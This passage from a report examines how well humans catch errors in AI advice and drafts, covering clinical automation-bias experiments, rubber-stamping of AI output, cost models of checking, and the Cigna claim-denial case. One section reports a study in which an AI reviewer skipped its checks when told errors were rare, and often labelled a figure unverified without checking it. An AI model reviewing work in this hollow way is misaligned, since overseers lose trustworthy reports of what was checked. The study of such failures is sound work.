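The plan would also make the figure harder to check. A hospital learns that a negative reading was wrong when someone else reads the image or when the woman is later found to have cancer. If radiologists stopped reading the negatives, the hospital would have to rely on later diagnoses, which can take years. Radiologists could read a random sample of the negatives, but with only 3 errors in 10,000, they would need to read tens of thousands of mammograms to get a reliable estimate, which would use up part of the savings.

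### AI advice where there is no specialist

The best quantitative evidence for giving AI to less qualified staff comes from Penda Health, a chain of primary care clinics in Nairobi. Most of its patients see clinical officers, who train for about three years plus an internship, less than doctors do, and treat conditions ranging from infections to high blood pressure. For most of these visits no specialist was available, so the alternative to a clinical officer with AI was the same officer without it.

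*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) compared clinicians who had an AI tool with clinicians who didn't, across 39,849 visits at 15 Penda clinics. The tool, AI Consult, ran on OpenAI's GPT-4o, and several of the paper's authors work for OpenAI. It read the clinician's notes during the visit and returned green for no concern, yellow for advice the clinician could open or ignore, or red for a warning. The clinician had to read a red warning before going on but could overrule it.

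Here the clinical officer makes the decision and the AI checks it for errors, which reverses the usual order. If the AI fails, the patient gets the same care they would have had without it, unless the officer accepts bad advice. At Kaiser, an error in the software or script leads directly to a wrong referral.

Independent physicians then rated the records of 5,666 visits. Clinicians with the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors than those without it, which means it prevented a diagnostic error in about one visit in 18 and a treatment error in about one in 14. Judging by these figures, clinicians with the tool still made diagnostic errors in more than a quarter of visits and treatment errors in nearly half. The physicians judged from the notes, so some of the improvement may be better note-taking. When Penda later asked patients how they were, 3.8% of those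 in the AI group and 4.3% of the others said they felt no better, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

Staff didn't all use the advice at first. In the AI group, 35% to 40% of visits ended with a red warning unresolved, about the same as in the other group, where the tool ran but didn't show clinicians its warnings. Penda then had colleagues coach the clinicians and tracked how each of them responded. The share of visits with unresolved warnings fell to about 20% in the AI group and stayed near 40% in the other. The clinicians also began to trigger fewer red warnings, which suggests they were learning from the tool's advice.

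The remaining 20% could be good judgement or neglect, because an officer who overrules a mistaken warning and one who ignores a correct warning look the same in the records. The study found no case in which the tool's advice had actively caused harm, but it didn't test whether officers would follow deliberately wrong advice, as some experiments have done with clinicians.

GPT-4o is now an old model, and a current one would probably catch more errors. The Penda result supports giving AI to clinical officers who would otherwise work alone. It is much weaker support for the changes at Kaiser and the New York hospitals, because Penda added a check to its patients' existing care, while Kaiser removed a check and Katz proposes removing one in New York.

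## How often do clinicians with less expertise accept wrong AI advice?

Researchers can test whether clinicians follow wrong advice by showing them cases, such as X-rays, with an AI's suggestion for each, and deliberately making some of the suggestions wrong. In the main experiments, less expert clinicians gave the right answer in between about a sixth and a half of the cases where the AI was wrong. More expert clinicians usually did better, but they also followed a lot of wrong advice.

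### How to read the results

A reader's accuracy on cases where the AI's advice is wrong is only roughly their detection rate, because they can reject the AI's answer and then choose another wrong one. The share of correct suggestions they reject is their false alarm rate.

Comparing cases with right and wrong AI advice can exaggerate the AI's influence, because the cases with wrong advice may be harder. Hedman, Kosuta and colleagues (2025), in *Diagnostic accuracy of otitis media with and without a fictitious AI support*, dealt with this by testing people without AI first. They showed 21 photographs of eardrums to 259 medical students and primary care doctors in Sweden and asked them to choose between a normal ear, fluid behind the eardrum and an acute infection. Participants then saw the same photographs with probability scores that were presented as an AI's but had been made up by one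 of the researchers. Three of the 21 sets of scores favoured the wrong diagnosis.

Without advice, participants were right on 67% of the photographs that would later come with right advice and 41% of those that would come with wrong advice. When they then saw the scores, they were right on 83% and 25%. The advice raised accuracy by 16 percentage points where it was right and lowered it by 16 points where it was wrong. The other 26 points of the 58-point gap between 83% and 25% came from differences between the two sets of photographs.

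Some studies count every answer that matches the AI's wrong suggestion as automation bias. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* does this for residents reading breast images. Unless we also know how people do on the same cases without AI, we can't tell how many of these mistakes they would have made anyway.

### Radiologists with more and less experience

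The best-known result comes from *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023), in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms and assigned each one a category from BI-RADS, a standard scale that helps doctors decide what to do next. The radiologists saw suggestions from what they thought was an AI. The first ten were all correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust it. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong.

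| Radiologists | Number | Accuracy when the suggestion was right | Accuracy when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 11 | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 11 | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 5 | 82.3% | 45.5% |

When the AI's suggestion was wrong, very experienced radiologists read the mammogram correctly more than twice as often as inexperienced ones, but experience made almost no difference when the suggestion was right. The very experienced group averaged more than 15 years' experience, according to RSNA's *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023), a press release from the journal's publisher, and still got more than half of the mammograms with wrong suggestions wrong. Inexperienced readers were especially likely to follow a suggested rating that was too high, which could send healthy women for unnecessary tests. All three experience groups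 disagreed with about a fifth of the correct suggestions.

The study didn't test the radiologists without AI, as Diagnostic Imaging notes, so we can't separate the effect of the wrong suggestions from the difficulty of the 12 mammograms. The most experienced group had only five people. Everyone tested was a radiologist, so the study compares levels of experience within a field and doesn't show what happens when the reviewer comes from outside it.

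*Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* describes a smaller experiment that did include a comparison without AI. Nine readers looked for aneurysms (bulges in a blood vessel) on brain scans where the AI had marked some harmless features as possible aneurysms. Inexperienced readers rated these scans as unremarkable in 19 of 30 readings without AI, but in only 7 of 30 when they saw its false findings. The count fell from 18 to 14 for moderately experienced readers and stayed at 19 for very experienced readers. Experience seems to have protected the very experienced readers completely, though 30 readings per group is a very small sample.

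Both experiments tested suggestions that gave the reader something to look at, but an AI can also mislead by failing to mark a cancer. In an eye-tracking study covered by AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*, the share of cancers the typical reader found (their sensitivity) fell from 71% to 39% when the AI had missed the cancer. Readers also spent less time looking at these cases.

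### Doctors and nurses outside the specialty

*Do as AI say* (Gaube, Suresh and colleagues, 2021) compared 138 radiologists with 127 doctors in internal or emergency medicine, who often look at chest X-rays but have less training in reading them. Each doctor diagnosed eight X-rays with written advice, which was wrong for two. The researchers randomly varied which two X-rays came with wrong advice, so those X-rays weren't systematically harder.

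About 28% of the radiologists misdiagnosed both X-rays that came with wrong advice, compared with 42% of the other doctors. Another 28% of the radiologists and 17% of the other doctors got both right, and the rest got one right. Accuracy on these X-rays was therefore about 50% for the radiologists and 38% for the others. Some of the difference probably reflects the radiologists' greater skill at reading X-rays, but nobody took the test without advice, so that effect can't be separated from how the doctors responded to wrong advice.

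Human experts had written all the advice, but the researchers told half the doctors that it came from an AI. The label made no clear difference to the doctors' accuracy. Radiologists rated the advice as worse when they thought an AI had produced it, but they followed it about as readily. An employer therefore can't assume that reviewers who say they distrust AI will catch more of its mistakes.

Nurses who judge a diagnosis are closer to generalist reviewers, since most don't diagnose patients independently. In *Clinicians’ Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes*, Choudhury, Shahsavar and Gurses (2026) asked 59 nurses and 9 doctors to accept or reject AI recommendations for 21 fictional patients. Eleven of the recommendations were wrong. After each case, participants won or lost ten points and learned whether the AI had been right.

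They accepted 374 of 748 wrong recommendations, or half, and rejected 112 of 680 right ones, or 16%. The 50 cases with no recorded decision are counted as rejections, and excluding them changes the figures to 52% and 13%. Participants rejected wrong recommendations three times as often as right ones and reported less trust in them, so they could tell good advice from bad to some extent. But they kept accepting wrong recommendations even though the feedback showed that the AI was wrong more than half the time. *Doctors vs. Algorithms* reports that physicians also struggle to learn from evidence that contradicts an AI's suggestions, so the problem may not be specific to nurses.

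The study included only nine doctors, too few for a comparison. Its participants came from a paid online panel, and the researchers didn't verify their qualifications. In a larger experiment, 223 doctors and nurses assessed wounds. Those with longer work experience were less likely to follow the AI's wrong recommendations, according to *Theoretical Exploration of Error Thresholds for Clinical AI Decision Support in Nursing* (Tajima, 2026).

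### Trainees and qualified staff

The most extreme figure comes from a very small study. Leroy, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Pediatric Autism Diagnosis Accuracy and Confidence*, gave each of 21 clinicians the records of four children and asked whether to refer them for an autism evaluation. For two of the children, an AI tool underlined relevant behaviour in the notes and suggested a diagnosis. When the suggestion was wrong, trainees were never right, while fully trained clinicians were right 67% of the time.

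Those percentages come from four decisions by trainees and six by trained clinicians. If training made no difference, a split at least this uneven would still turn up about one time in 13. The researchers also left a sentence in one child's notes saying the child had autism. The AI suggested otherwise, and four of the six clinicians who saw its suggestion got the case wrong. But three of the six who read the same notes without the AI also got it wrong, so the AI may not have caused most of those errors.

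A larger study, *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis* (Rainey, Bond and colleagues, 2025), compared 54 student radiographers with 40 qualified ones. Radiographers take X-rays, and some are also trained to report on them. Both groups looked for fractures and other problems in X-rays of arms and hands. The study used a real AI, which had done well in the laboratory but was right on only 12 of the 21 examinations.

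Wrong advice lowered the students' accuracy by 9.6 percentage points and the qualified radiographers' by 4.3. Right advice raised accuracy by 13.0 points for the students and 14.7 for the radiographers. Students said the AI's diagnosis had changed their minds in 33% of cases, compared with 19% for the radiographers. This pattern fits the idea that less expert people are easier to mislead, but the radiographers weren't significantly more accurate than the students in any condition.

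The before-and-after figures also measure slightly different things, because participants gave their first answers one image at a time and their last answers after seeing every image in the examination. Some of the improvement may come from the extra views. If so, wrong advice did more harm than the figures show.

In the eardrum experiment, wrong advice lowered the most experienced doctors' accuracy by 20 points and the students' by 18. The doctors still did better, because they started at 56% on those photographs and the students at 35%. Hedman and colleagues conclude that less experienced doctors were misled more often, but the difference was modest. By their measure, the least experienced doctors abandoned about 55% of their initially correct answers on these photographs, and the most experienced about 47%.

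### Experts who reject good advice

When an AI is usually right, ignoring it can cause more errors than following it. Roser, Meinikheim and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence‐assisted Endoscopy and Examiner Confidence*, studied 22 doctors who examine the gullet with a camera. The doctors watched videos of Barrett's oesophagus, a change in the gullet's lining that can lead to cancer, and judged whether the lining had begun to turn cancerous. In the main comparison, they judged each video first without AI and then with it.

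The AI was right about 85% of the time, and its help raised the doctors' accuracy from about 69% to 74%. In 16% of all decisions, the doctor's final answer was wrong although the AI was right. Doctors abandoned a right answer after wrong advice in only 2% of all decisions.

Expertise made little visible difference to how the doctors handled wrong advice. On videos where the AI was wrong, experts abandoned 28% of their initially right answers and non-experts abandoned 29%. When the AI was right and the doctor's first answer was wrong, non-experts switched to the right answer 38% of the time and experts 28%. Roser and colleagues also report that experts were more likely to abandon a right answer that the AI agreed with, but this happened only five times among experts and six among non-experts. The paper lists four experts and 18 non-experts, but its decision counts fit six experts and 16 non-experts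 better, which is another reason to be cautious about small differences between the groups.

Doctors who always followed the AI would have got about 11 percentage points more cases right. The suggested gain of around 16% does not subtract the 5% of cases in which the doctors were right and the AI was wrong. The net gain is still large, which counts against the assumption that an expert check always makes an AI safer.

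Doctors have ignored good advice in other studies too. Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, reviews a trial in which doctors who could use GPT-4 scored 76% on difficult diagnostic cases, doctors without it scored 74%, and GPT-4 alone scored 92%. Choudhury and colleagues cite a study of 223 dermatologists who mostly relied on their own judgement rather than AI advice.

People with less expertise often have more to gain from AI because they perform worse without it and are more willing to change their minds, but the evidence for this is mixed. *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine*, a review of 45 papers, found that experts may benefit less than non-experts, though some results suggested the opposite. In the eardrum experiment, every group gained 10 to 12 points overall.

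Experts can also need help from AI. Cırıl, Yıldız and Akarca (2026), in *Artificial intelligence as a second reader for pneumothorax detection*, showed 20 chest X-rays to 231 emergency department doctors in Türkiye. Half of the X-rays showed a pneumothorax (collapsed lung), some of them subtle. Without AI, emergency specialists recognised only 63% of the subtle cases, compared with 50% for general practitioners. After seeing the AI's markings, specialists wanted a CT scan in 55% of the subtle cases, up from 12.5%, and general practitioners in 53%, up from 17%.

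Cırıl and colleagues conclude that experience is not a "sufficient safeguard". That is fair for missed diagnoses, but their experiment can't show whether experience protects against wrong advice, because every AI result in it was right. They also count a case as caught if the doctor either recognised it at first or ordered a scan later, so later decisions can only raise the count, and it would miss any harm the AI did. By this measure, general practitioners with AI caught 80% of the subtle cases and specialists 92%.

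### How the AI's error rate changes the result

Tajima uses a simple formula for the combined error rate of a clinician and an AI. If *R* is the chance that the clinician follows the AI, *A* is the AI's accuracy and *p* is the clinician's own accuracy, then

Combined error rate = *R* × (1 − *A*) + (1 − *R*) × (1 − *p*).

The first part covers wrong advice that the clinician follows, and the second covers mistakes the clinician makes after overruling the AI. If clinicians are equally likely to follow right and wrong advice, the AI reduces errors whenever it is more accurate than they are, so the same AI can help a novice and harm an expert. If clinicians can tell good advice from bad, even an AI somewhat less accurate than they are can help.

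An employer that wants to replace experts needs to compare the less expert person using AI with the expert who used to do the work. The eardrum results allow this comparison for one task. The table shows estimated accuracy at different AI error rates for medical students and for doctors with at least 11 years' experience. The estimates assume that people would respond to right and wrong advice as they did in the experiment, and that the AI would be wrong about photographs as hard as the three in the study.

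| AI error rate | AI alone | Students | Students with AI | Experienced doctors | Experienced doctors with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 95% | 67% | 80% | 70% | 84% |
| 14% (as tested) | 86% | 64% | 74% | 69% | 80% |
| 30% | 70% | 59% | 63% | 67% | 72% |
| 50% | 50% | 52% | 50% | 64% | 62% |

Students with AI beat experienced doctors without it as long as the AI's error rate is below about 24%. This is the best evidence in these experiments for giving the job to less expert staff. But when the AI was wrong, the students got only 17% of cases right, while the experienced doctors got 56% right on their own. If many clinics used the same AI, they would tend to make the same mistakes on the same kinds of patient.

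Experienced doctors using the AI are more accurate than students using it at every error rate in the table. When the AI is wrong only 5% of the time, though, it is more accurate alone than with either group. The AI would have to be wrong half the time before students' judgement improved its accuracy, and about 27% of the time before experienced doctors' judgement did. On this task, an employer with a very accurate AI would lose accuracy by letting either group overrule it. In practice, though, a doctor can also examine the child and ask questions, which isn't possible with a photograph shown for 30 seconds.

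If the nurses checked 1,000 recommendations, 5% of them wrong, and behaved as they did in the experiment, they would reject 25 of the 50 wrong recommendations and about 156 of the 950 right ones. Rejecting a right recommendation could hurt the patient if the nurse then withheld the treatment, but asking a doctor for a second opinion would mostly take extra time.

Tajima also estimates that an AI must be about 89% accurate for novices to use it on complex tasks with an error rate below 10%. The model assumes that clinicians are always right when they don't follow the AI, which is very generous to novices. The data on how much people rely on AI came from online workers who predicted the results of speed dates. The 89% figure is useful for illustrating the method, but a hospital shouldn't adopt it as a standard.

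### From experiments to clinics

The share of AI advice that was wrong in these experiments ranged from 14% in the eardrum experiment to 52% in the one with nurses, and was 25% for chest X-rays and 30% for mammograms. Researchers need many errors to get a usable result from a short session. An AI that a hospital would buy should be wrong less often, so patients would suffer less harm overall than the accuracy figures suggest. But clinicians might catch a smaller share of the errors, as the undergraduates sorting blood cells did when cancerous cells were rarer.

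Another limitation of experiments with made-up AI suggestions is that the researchers choose which cases the AI gets wrong. A reviewer is most valuable when the AI fails on cases that people find easy, as Rainey and colleagues' real AI did. Before seeing its advice, participants were right 62% of the time on the X-rays it got wrong and only 49% on those it got right. In the eardrum experiment, the made-up errors fell on photographs that people already found hard. An employer would have to look at its own AI's mistakes to know whether they fall on easy or hard cases.

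Studies that use photographs or stored scans also give every participant the same images, but in practice the person using the AI may have to produce the image. *Artificial Intelligence for Thyroid Nodule Diagnosis* describes an experiment in which 20 operators used ultrasound to scan the same five patients. The AI didn't improve their decisions about who needed a biopsy, and its accuracy ranged from 40% to 100% depending on who did the scanning. A less skilled operator may therefore get worse advice from the same AI and be less able to spot it. The experiment included only five patients, so it suggests this risk but doesn't reliably measure it.

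Results from real care can be much more encouraging. Sánchez describes a Swedish breast screening trial of almost 106,000 women, in which reading with AI support found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 for standard double reading. AI support also cut the reading workload by 44%, and the number of cancers that appeared between screening rounds didn't rise. The trial shows that a good AI can help a working screening programme. But the programme still used trained readers, so the results don't support giving the job to people who can't read mammograms.

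In *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, Strong, Rogers and colleagues (2026) reviewed 140 studies, 121 of which reported positive results. Most measured short-term task performance, and few measured patient outcomes. Short studies can't show how months of routine use affect checking, such as whether doctors start sending AI drafts unedited. They also can't show whether experts' own skills decline, as one colonoscopy study suggests they may.

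Many of these results also involve older or invented systems. Rainey and colleagues collected their data in 2021, and the GPT-4 trial used a model now far behind the best. Newer AI makes fewer mistakes, but it can also explain its advice fluently and at length. Clinicians might find a convincing explanation of a wrong diagnosis harder to reject than a category or a percentage.

Almost everyone in these experiments had some clinical training. The medical students had finished their ear, nose and throat course, and the doctors outside radiology regularly looked at chest X-rays. People with no clinical training, such as the unlicensed operators at Kaiser, would probably catch even fewer wrong suggestions if asked to check an AI's medical advice, but none of these experiments tested them.

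## When does review turn into rubber-stamping?

In the experiments on wrong advice, participants had to give their own answer or verdict on each case. At work, a reviewer can usually approve an AI's output with one click, whether or not they have read it, and the company's records look the same either way.

The acceptance rate can't show whether reviewers are checking the AI's output or rubber-stamping it, because it depends on the AI's accuracy as well as on the reviewers' care. If a reviewer approves an item in less time than anyone would need to read it, no check took place. A longer time proves less, because the reviewer may have been doing something else. The most direct evidence of rubber-stamping is unchanged approval of an output that the organisation knows to be wrong. An organisation can measure how often this happens by deliberately adding errors to the output and recording the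 share that reviewers miss.

A reviewer who passes an error may have been unable to see it, may have seen it and done nothing, or may have had no time or reason to look. An employer needs to know which, because extra time won't help someone who can't see the error, and training won't help someone who never opens the file. The employer can test this by handing the item back with plenty of time and a warning that it contains an error. A reviewer who still can't find the error lacks the knowledge or the source material. One who finds it quickly either hadn't looked properly or had decided to let it go.

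### Doctors who send AI-drafted messages

In a simulation by Biro and colleagues (2025), cited earlier for its low detection rates, 20 primary care doctors reviewed 18 AI-drafted replies to patients. Four of the drafts contained serious errors, according to Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages*. One misspelled the name of a medicine, one gave outdated advice on Covid vaccines, and one overlooked urgent signs of a possible blood clot. The fourth answered a message about a child with signs of diabetic ketoacidosis, a life-threatening complication of diabetes, with generic advice about stomach viruses.

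At least 13 of the 20 doctors missed each error, and only one caught all four. Seven to nine doctors sent each faulty draft without changing a word, so at least four others must have edited the draft but left the error in. An employer that treats edits as proof of checking would have counted these doctors as careful.

Primary care doctors learn to recognise blood clots and ketoacidosis, so lack of expertise doesn't explain these results well. In a survey afterwards, 90% said they trusted the AI and 75% thought the drafts were safe to use. The researchers suspect that seeing mostly good drafts made the doctors less vigilant. That is plausible, but the simulation can't distinguish this effect from tiredness, or from doctors taking less care because the patients were fictitious.

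Doctors in real clinics seem more sceptical of AI drafts. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* found that few doctors in pilot projects used the drafts, and those who did nearly always had to edit them before sending. *Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* (2025) found from the logs of 75 health professionals in New York that they used the drafts 19.4% of the time. These figures make mass rubber-stamping of patient messages less likely, though they don't show how many errors remained in the drafts that doctors sent.

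Editing an AI's reply to a patient may also take a doctor more time than writing one, according to researchers who analysed 146,000 conversations between patients and their doctors (Dartmouth, *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients*, 2026). A doctor can ignore the draft and write the reply, but a generalist reviewer has to approve the draft, edit it or find an expert. When no expert is available, approving the draft is the easiest way to clear the queue.

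### Errors the reviewer cannot see

Generalists often miss errors because they don't know enough to recognise them, as happened with the marketing professionals who judged data analyses. People an organisation considers experts can miss errors for the same reason.

In *EduPanel*, Dong, Lin and Lee (2026) had 12 people with teaching experience score 12 educational videos, first on their own and then with an AI's scores and reasons in front of them. One biology video wrongly placed DNA copying in the first stage of meiosis, the cell division that produces eggs and sperm. Cells copy their DNA before meiosis begins. On their own, all 12 raters accepted the explanation as essentially correct, and one commented that they didn't know enough to judge it. The AI flagged the mistake.

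These raters were experts in teaching but, on this question, generalists in biology, so they could have watched the video with full attention and still missed the error. Anyone could have settled the question with a textbook, but only if they had suspected a problem. If the raters had approved the video for schools, their approval would have looked like an expert's.

### Errors the reviewer sees but lets through

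The same study is sometimes relevant to reviewers who notice an error and fail to act, though less than it first appears. Dong and colleagues planted errors by changing some of the AI's scores by at least two points on a five-point scale, and 26 of these errors were usable. Raters knew the AI could be wrong, but not that anyone had planted errors. They rated how far they agreed with each AI score and could then revise their own earlier score.

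| | Seeded errors | Correct AI scores |
|---|---|---|
| Average agreement with the AI (1 to 5) | 2.73 | 3.85 |
| Ratings that clearly disagreed with the AI | 44% | 10% |
| Ratings where the person revised their own score | 21% | 17% |

The raters found the seeded errors less credible. Counting clear disagreement as detection, they caught 44% of them, with a 10% false alarm rate. Detection rose with the size of the error, from 29% for a two-point change to 55% for a four-point change. But the raters revised their own scores almost as rarely when the AI was wrong as when it was right. Dong and colleagues conclude that experts often recognise a bad output without changing their ratings.

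That conclusion is accurate, but it is weak evidence of a failure to act, because the raters were revising their own scores and not the AI's. A rater who gave a video a 4 and then saw the AI give it a 1 could disagree with the AI and rightly keep the 4. Only 17% of the revisions made after seeing a seeded error moved towards the wrong score and away from the right one, which is about 11 of 312 ratings. A proper test would ask raters to approve or block the AI's score before it reached a teacher, then count how many approved a score they had said they disagreed with.

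Tate and Yang offer more direct evidence, though it comes from a panel discussion and conversations with organisations and includes no counts. They report that some expert reviewers who are told to check AI-written reports "let it go" because they can't keep up with the speed and volume. These reviewers probably let through reports they had doubts about as well as reports they barely read. If an AI-assisted colleague can produce a report every half hour and a proper review takes three hours, one colleague can keep six reviewers busy.

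A generalist may also let a doubt go because they can't explain to a busy specialist why something looks wrong.

### When checking doesn't pay

A reviewer may also skip the check because it isn't worth the time. Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, calculates when this is so. Suppose a full check takes 27 minutes and always finds the error, while an escaped error costs 600 minutes to deal with later. If a share *q* of drafts is wrong, approving drafts unread costs an average of 600 × *q* minutes each. Checking costs 27 minutes, ignoring the time to fix what it finds. The two costs are equal when

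*q* = 27 ÷ 600 = 4.5%.

Suppose each wrong draft that goes unchecked loses 600 minutes. If 10% of drafts are wrong, skipping the check loses an average of 60 minutes per draft, which is longer than the check takes, so the reviewer should check. If the employer then buys a better AI that is wrong only 2% of the time, skipping loses an average of 12 minutes, less than half the time a check takes. A sensible reviewer would stop checking, and a sensible employer would stop requiring it, provided the 600 minutes cover all the harm. Skipping the check becomes rubber-stamping when the reviewer still signs the drafts, or the employer still tells customers that someone checks every draft.

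The threshold for a real reviewer is often higher, because most of the damage falls on someone else. If the reviewer bears only 60 of the 600 minutes, checking saves the reviewer time only when more than 45% of drafts are wrong.

A reviewer who catches fewer errors also has less reason to check. Using the illustrative detection rates given at the start, a 27-minute check is worthwhile for an expert who catches 80% of errors once the AI's error rate exceeds 5.6%. For a generalist who catches 30%, the error rate must exceed 15%. So at an error rate of 10%, it makes sense for the expert to check and for the generalist to approve everything unread.

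Lijo also considers a reviewer who can choose how long to look. The chance of finding an error rises quickly in the first few minutes and then more slowly. After *V* minutes, the chance of having missed it is e^(−*V*/κ), where κ is the average time needed to find it. If finding an error takes 5 minutes on average, fixing it takes 10 and missing it causes a loss equal to 600 minutes, looking is worthwhile only when the error rate, *q*, is above 5 ÷ (600 − 10), or about 0.85%. Above that level, the best review time is 5 × ln(*q* ÷ 0.85%) minutes. The table applies this formula.

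| AI error rate | Best checking time per draft | Drafts that still reach the customer with an error |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 17.8 minutes | 0.85% |
| 10% | 12.3 minutes | 0.85% |
| 3% | 6.3 minutes | 0.85% |
| 1% | 0.8 minutes | 0.85% |
| 0.5% | None | 0.5% |

As the AI's error rate falls from 30% to 1%, the reviewer spends 17 fewer minutes on each draft, but the customer gets as many errors as before. The customer benefits only when the AI is good enough for the reviewer to stop checking altogether. The exact result depends on the assumed search pattern and on the reviewer knowing the true error rate. It also assumes that the reviewer could find every error with enough time, which isn't true for a generalist.

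### What happens when the reviewer trusts the AI too much

Lijo tested part of this on an AI reviewer, not on people. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5.5 checked AI-drafted briefs containing nine figures from company filings. The 27 and 600 minutes come from its instructions, not from workplace measurements. The instructions set each of the nine lookups at 3 minutes and a missed error at 10 hours.

When the instructions correctly gave the error rate as 2%, the model looked nothing up in three quarters of its reviews. At 10% and above, it checked every figure. Lijo then gave it drafts of which 30% were wrong, but said that only 3% were. A wrong figure got through in 22.5% of the briefs, compared with none when the model was told the true rate. Whenever it looked up the line that exposed a wrong figure, it corrected the figure, so it missed errors only when it hadn't looked up that line.

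A further instruction to treat the 3% figure as unverified didn't help much. In 26 of 40 reviews, the model labeled the figure unverified but checked nothing.

People may respond differently, since few do this arithmetic before opening a document. But they can come to underestimate the error rate without anyone misleading them, because a reviewer who stops checking also stops finding errors.

An employer can avoid this by measuring the error rate before it relaxes the checks. Lijo estimates that it needs about 67 audited drafts in a row without an error to be 95% confident that fewer than 4.5% of drafts are wrong. At 27 minutes each, the audits take about 30 hours, which is not long for work that an organisation produces every day. But the auditors have to be able to recognise the errors, so 67 clean audits by a generalist would be much weaker evidence.

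Most office documents are also harder to check than nine figures, because it isn't clear when the check is complete. In *AI Is Still So Riddled With Errors* (Wilkins, 2026), Karen Feigh, a professor of cognitive engineering at Georgia Tech, argues that people usually know when they have finished making something, but not when they have checked enough. When checking, they don't know whether there is an error, where it might be or what it would look like. A reviewer under pressure can therefore stop almost anywhere and feel that they have done the job.

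### Code that nobody reviewed

Software teams log whether anyone reviewed a change before it went into the product, so skipped reviews are easier to count in software than in most jobs. Faros' *The Acceleration Whiplash* (2026) analyses such records from 22,000 developers on 4,000 teams. It reports that pull requests merged without any review rose by 31.3% between the two quarters when each team used AI least and the two when it used AI most.

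The 31.3% figure is an increase, not the share of code that goes unreviewed. Faros doesn't seem to give the starting level, but if 4% of pull requests skipped review before, a rise of that size would bring the share to about 5.3%. The figure could refer to either the number of unreviewed pull requests or their share. If it refers to the number, the share rose by only about 13%, because developers merged 16.2% more pull requests overall.

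On the other hand, Faros counts a review by an AI as a review. AI tools went from reviewing none of the pull requests in its data to reviewing a quarter of them, so the number that no human reviewed may have risen faster than the headline figure.

Faros sells software for managing the problems it reports, and its *Frequently Asked Questions* page notes that the findings apply to organisations on its own platform. The report also compares different periods, so other changes at these companies could have contributed. Still, other figures in the report fit the idea that reviewers are overloaded. The average pull request grew by about half, and the median time in review was more than five times as long.

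In *Agentic Code Review* (2026), the software engineer Addy Osmani argues that reviewers couldn't keep up, so people began merging unread code and got used to it, without anyone deciding to stop reviewing. The Faros data can't confirm this, but his account matches what Tate and Yang heard from reviewers of reports.

Careless approval is harder to find than a merge without review because it looks like a review in the log. Osmani reports, citing Anthropic, that only 16% of the company's pull requests received a substantive review before it introduced its AI code reviewer. Many of the rest, Osmani says, got a glance and an approval. Anthropic sells the reviewing tool, and some small changes need only a glance, so 84% is too high an estimate of rubber-stamping. But the reviewers were experienced engineers at a leading AI company, so inability to read the code doesn't explain the careless approvals.

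### Cigna's 1.2 seconds

The best-known accusation of rubber-stamping predates today's AI and concerns doctors at the US health insurer Cigna. In *How Cigna Saves Millions by Having Its Doctors Reject Claims*, Rucker, Miller and Armstrong (2023) reported for ProPublica that the doctors were rejecting claims without opening patients' files. "We literally click and submit," one former company doctor told them. Cigna used a system called PxDx ("procedure-to-diagnosis") to pick out the claims.

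Over two months in 2022, Cigna's doctors reportedly denied more than 300,000 requests for payment this way, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each, or about 100 hours in total. According to a lawsuit covered in Axios' *AI lawsuits spread to health* (2023), one medical director rejected 60,000 claims in a single month. At 1.2 seconds each, this would take 20 hours. Spending two minutes on each claim would take 2,000 hours, about a year of full-time work.

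If these figures are right, nobody could have read the files in the time spent on each one. The denials may still have been correct, because a simple rule may well be right about most simple claims. Cigna says that PxDx speeds up payment for common, fairly inexpensive tests and treatments, that it applies only after the patient has been treated, and that most patients pay nothing extra even when it leads to a denial. Cigna also says that it "is not powered by AI or an algorithm" (Hilton (2025), in *California Judge gives Cigna a (partial) win in improper claim denial lawsuit*).

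Cigna's health plans promised that a medical director would decide whether care was medically necessary. In March 2025, Judge Dale Drozd rejected Cigna's reading of that promise, under which an algorithm could decide "so long as a medical director pushes the button". His reasoning is a useful general test for rubber-stamping because it depends on what the approval was supposed to mean, not on whether the decision was correct.

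The ruling only decided which legal claims could go ahead, so it didn't establish what Cigna's doctors did. The court also agreed with Cigna that three of the six plaintiffs lacked standing on some counts, after the company produced evidence that PxDx hadn't denied their insurance claims, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI, Algorithm-Based Health Insurer Denials Pose New Legal Threat*.

The two sides were still gathering evidence in the case on 24 August 2026, when they filed the *Joint Stipulation and [Proposed] Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026). Two named plaintiffs remained, and the evidence included nearly 2.1 million pages of documents from Cigna. An *Order of Dismissal* (2026) from earlier that month had removed one other plaintiff but left the case in place. The plaintiffs proposed to ask by 29 October for permission to represent a wider class of patients, and the trial date is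 30 November 2027. A similar class action over PxDx is under way in Connecticut.

### Experts without time and generalists with plenty

Cigna's medical directors and the doctors in Biro's simulation had medical training, and the engineers who approve pull requests can program. Their expertise didn't help with files they didn't open or drafts they only skimmed. Some errors take an expert to catch, but the expert still has to read the work.

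A generalist can catch more errors than an overloaded expert. Suppose the expert properly reads a quarter of the drafts, catches 80% of the errors in those and approves the rest unread. The expert then catches 20% of all errors. A generalist who reads every draft and catches 30% of the errors does better, and probably costs less. An employer whose experts have more AI output than they can review could replace them with generalists and truthfully report that errors fell.

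But the two would catch different errors. The expert's 20% would include some wrong methods and missing steps, which the generalist would miss however long they looked. If those are the errors that injure patients or bring down a website, relying on the generalist could cause more harm even though fewer errors get through. The employer would do better to have the generalist handle the visible errors and give the expert enough time to look for the others.

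## What expertise is lost when experts stop doing or checking the work?

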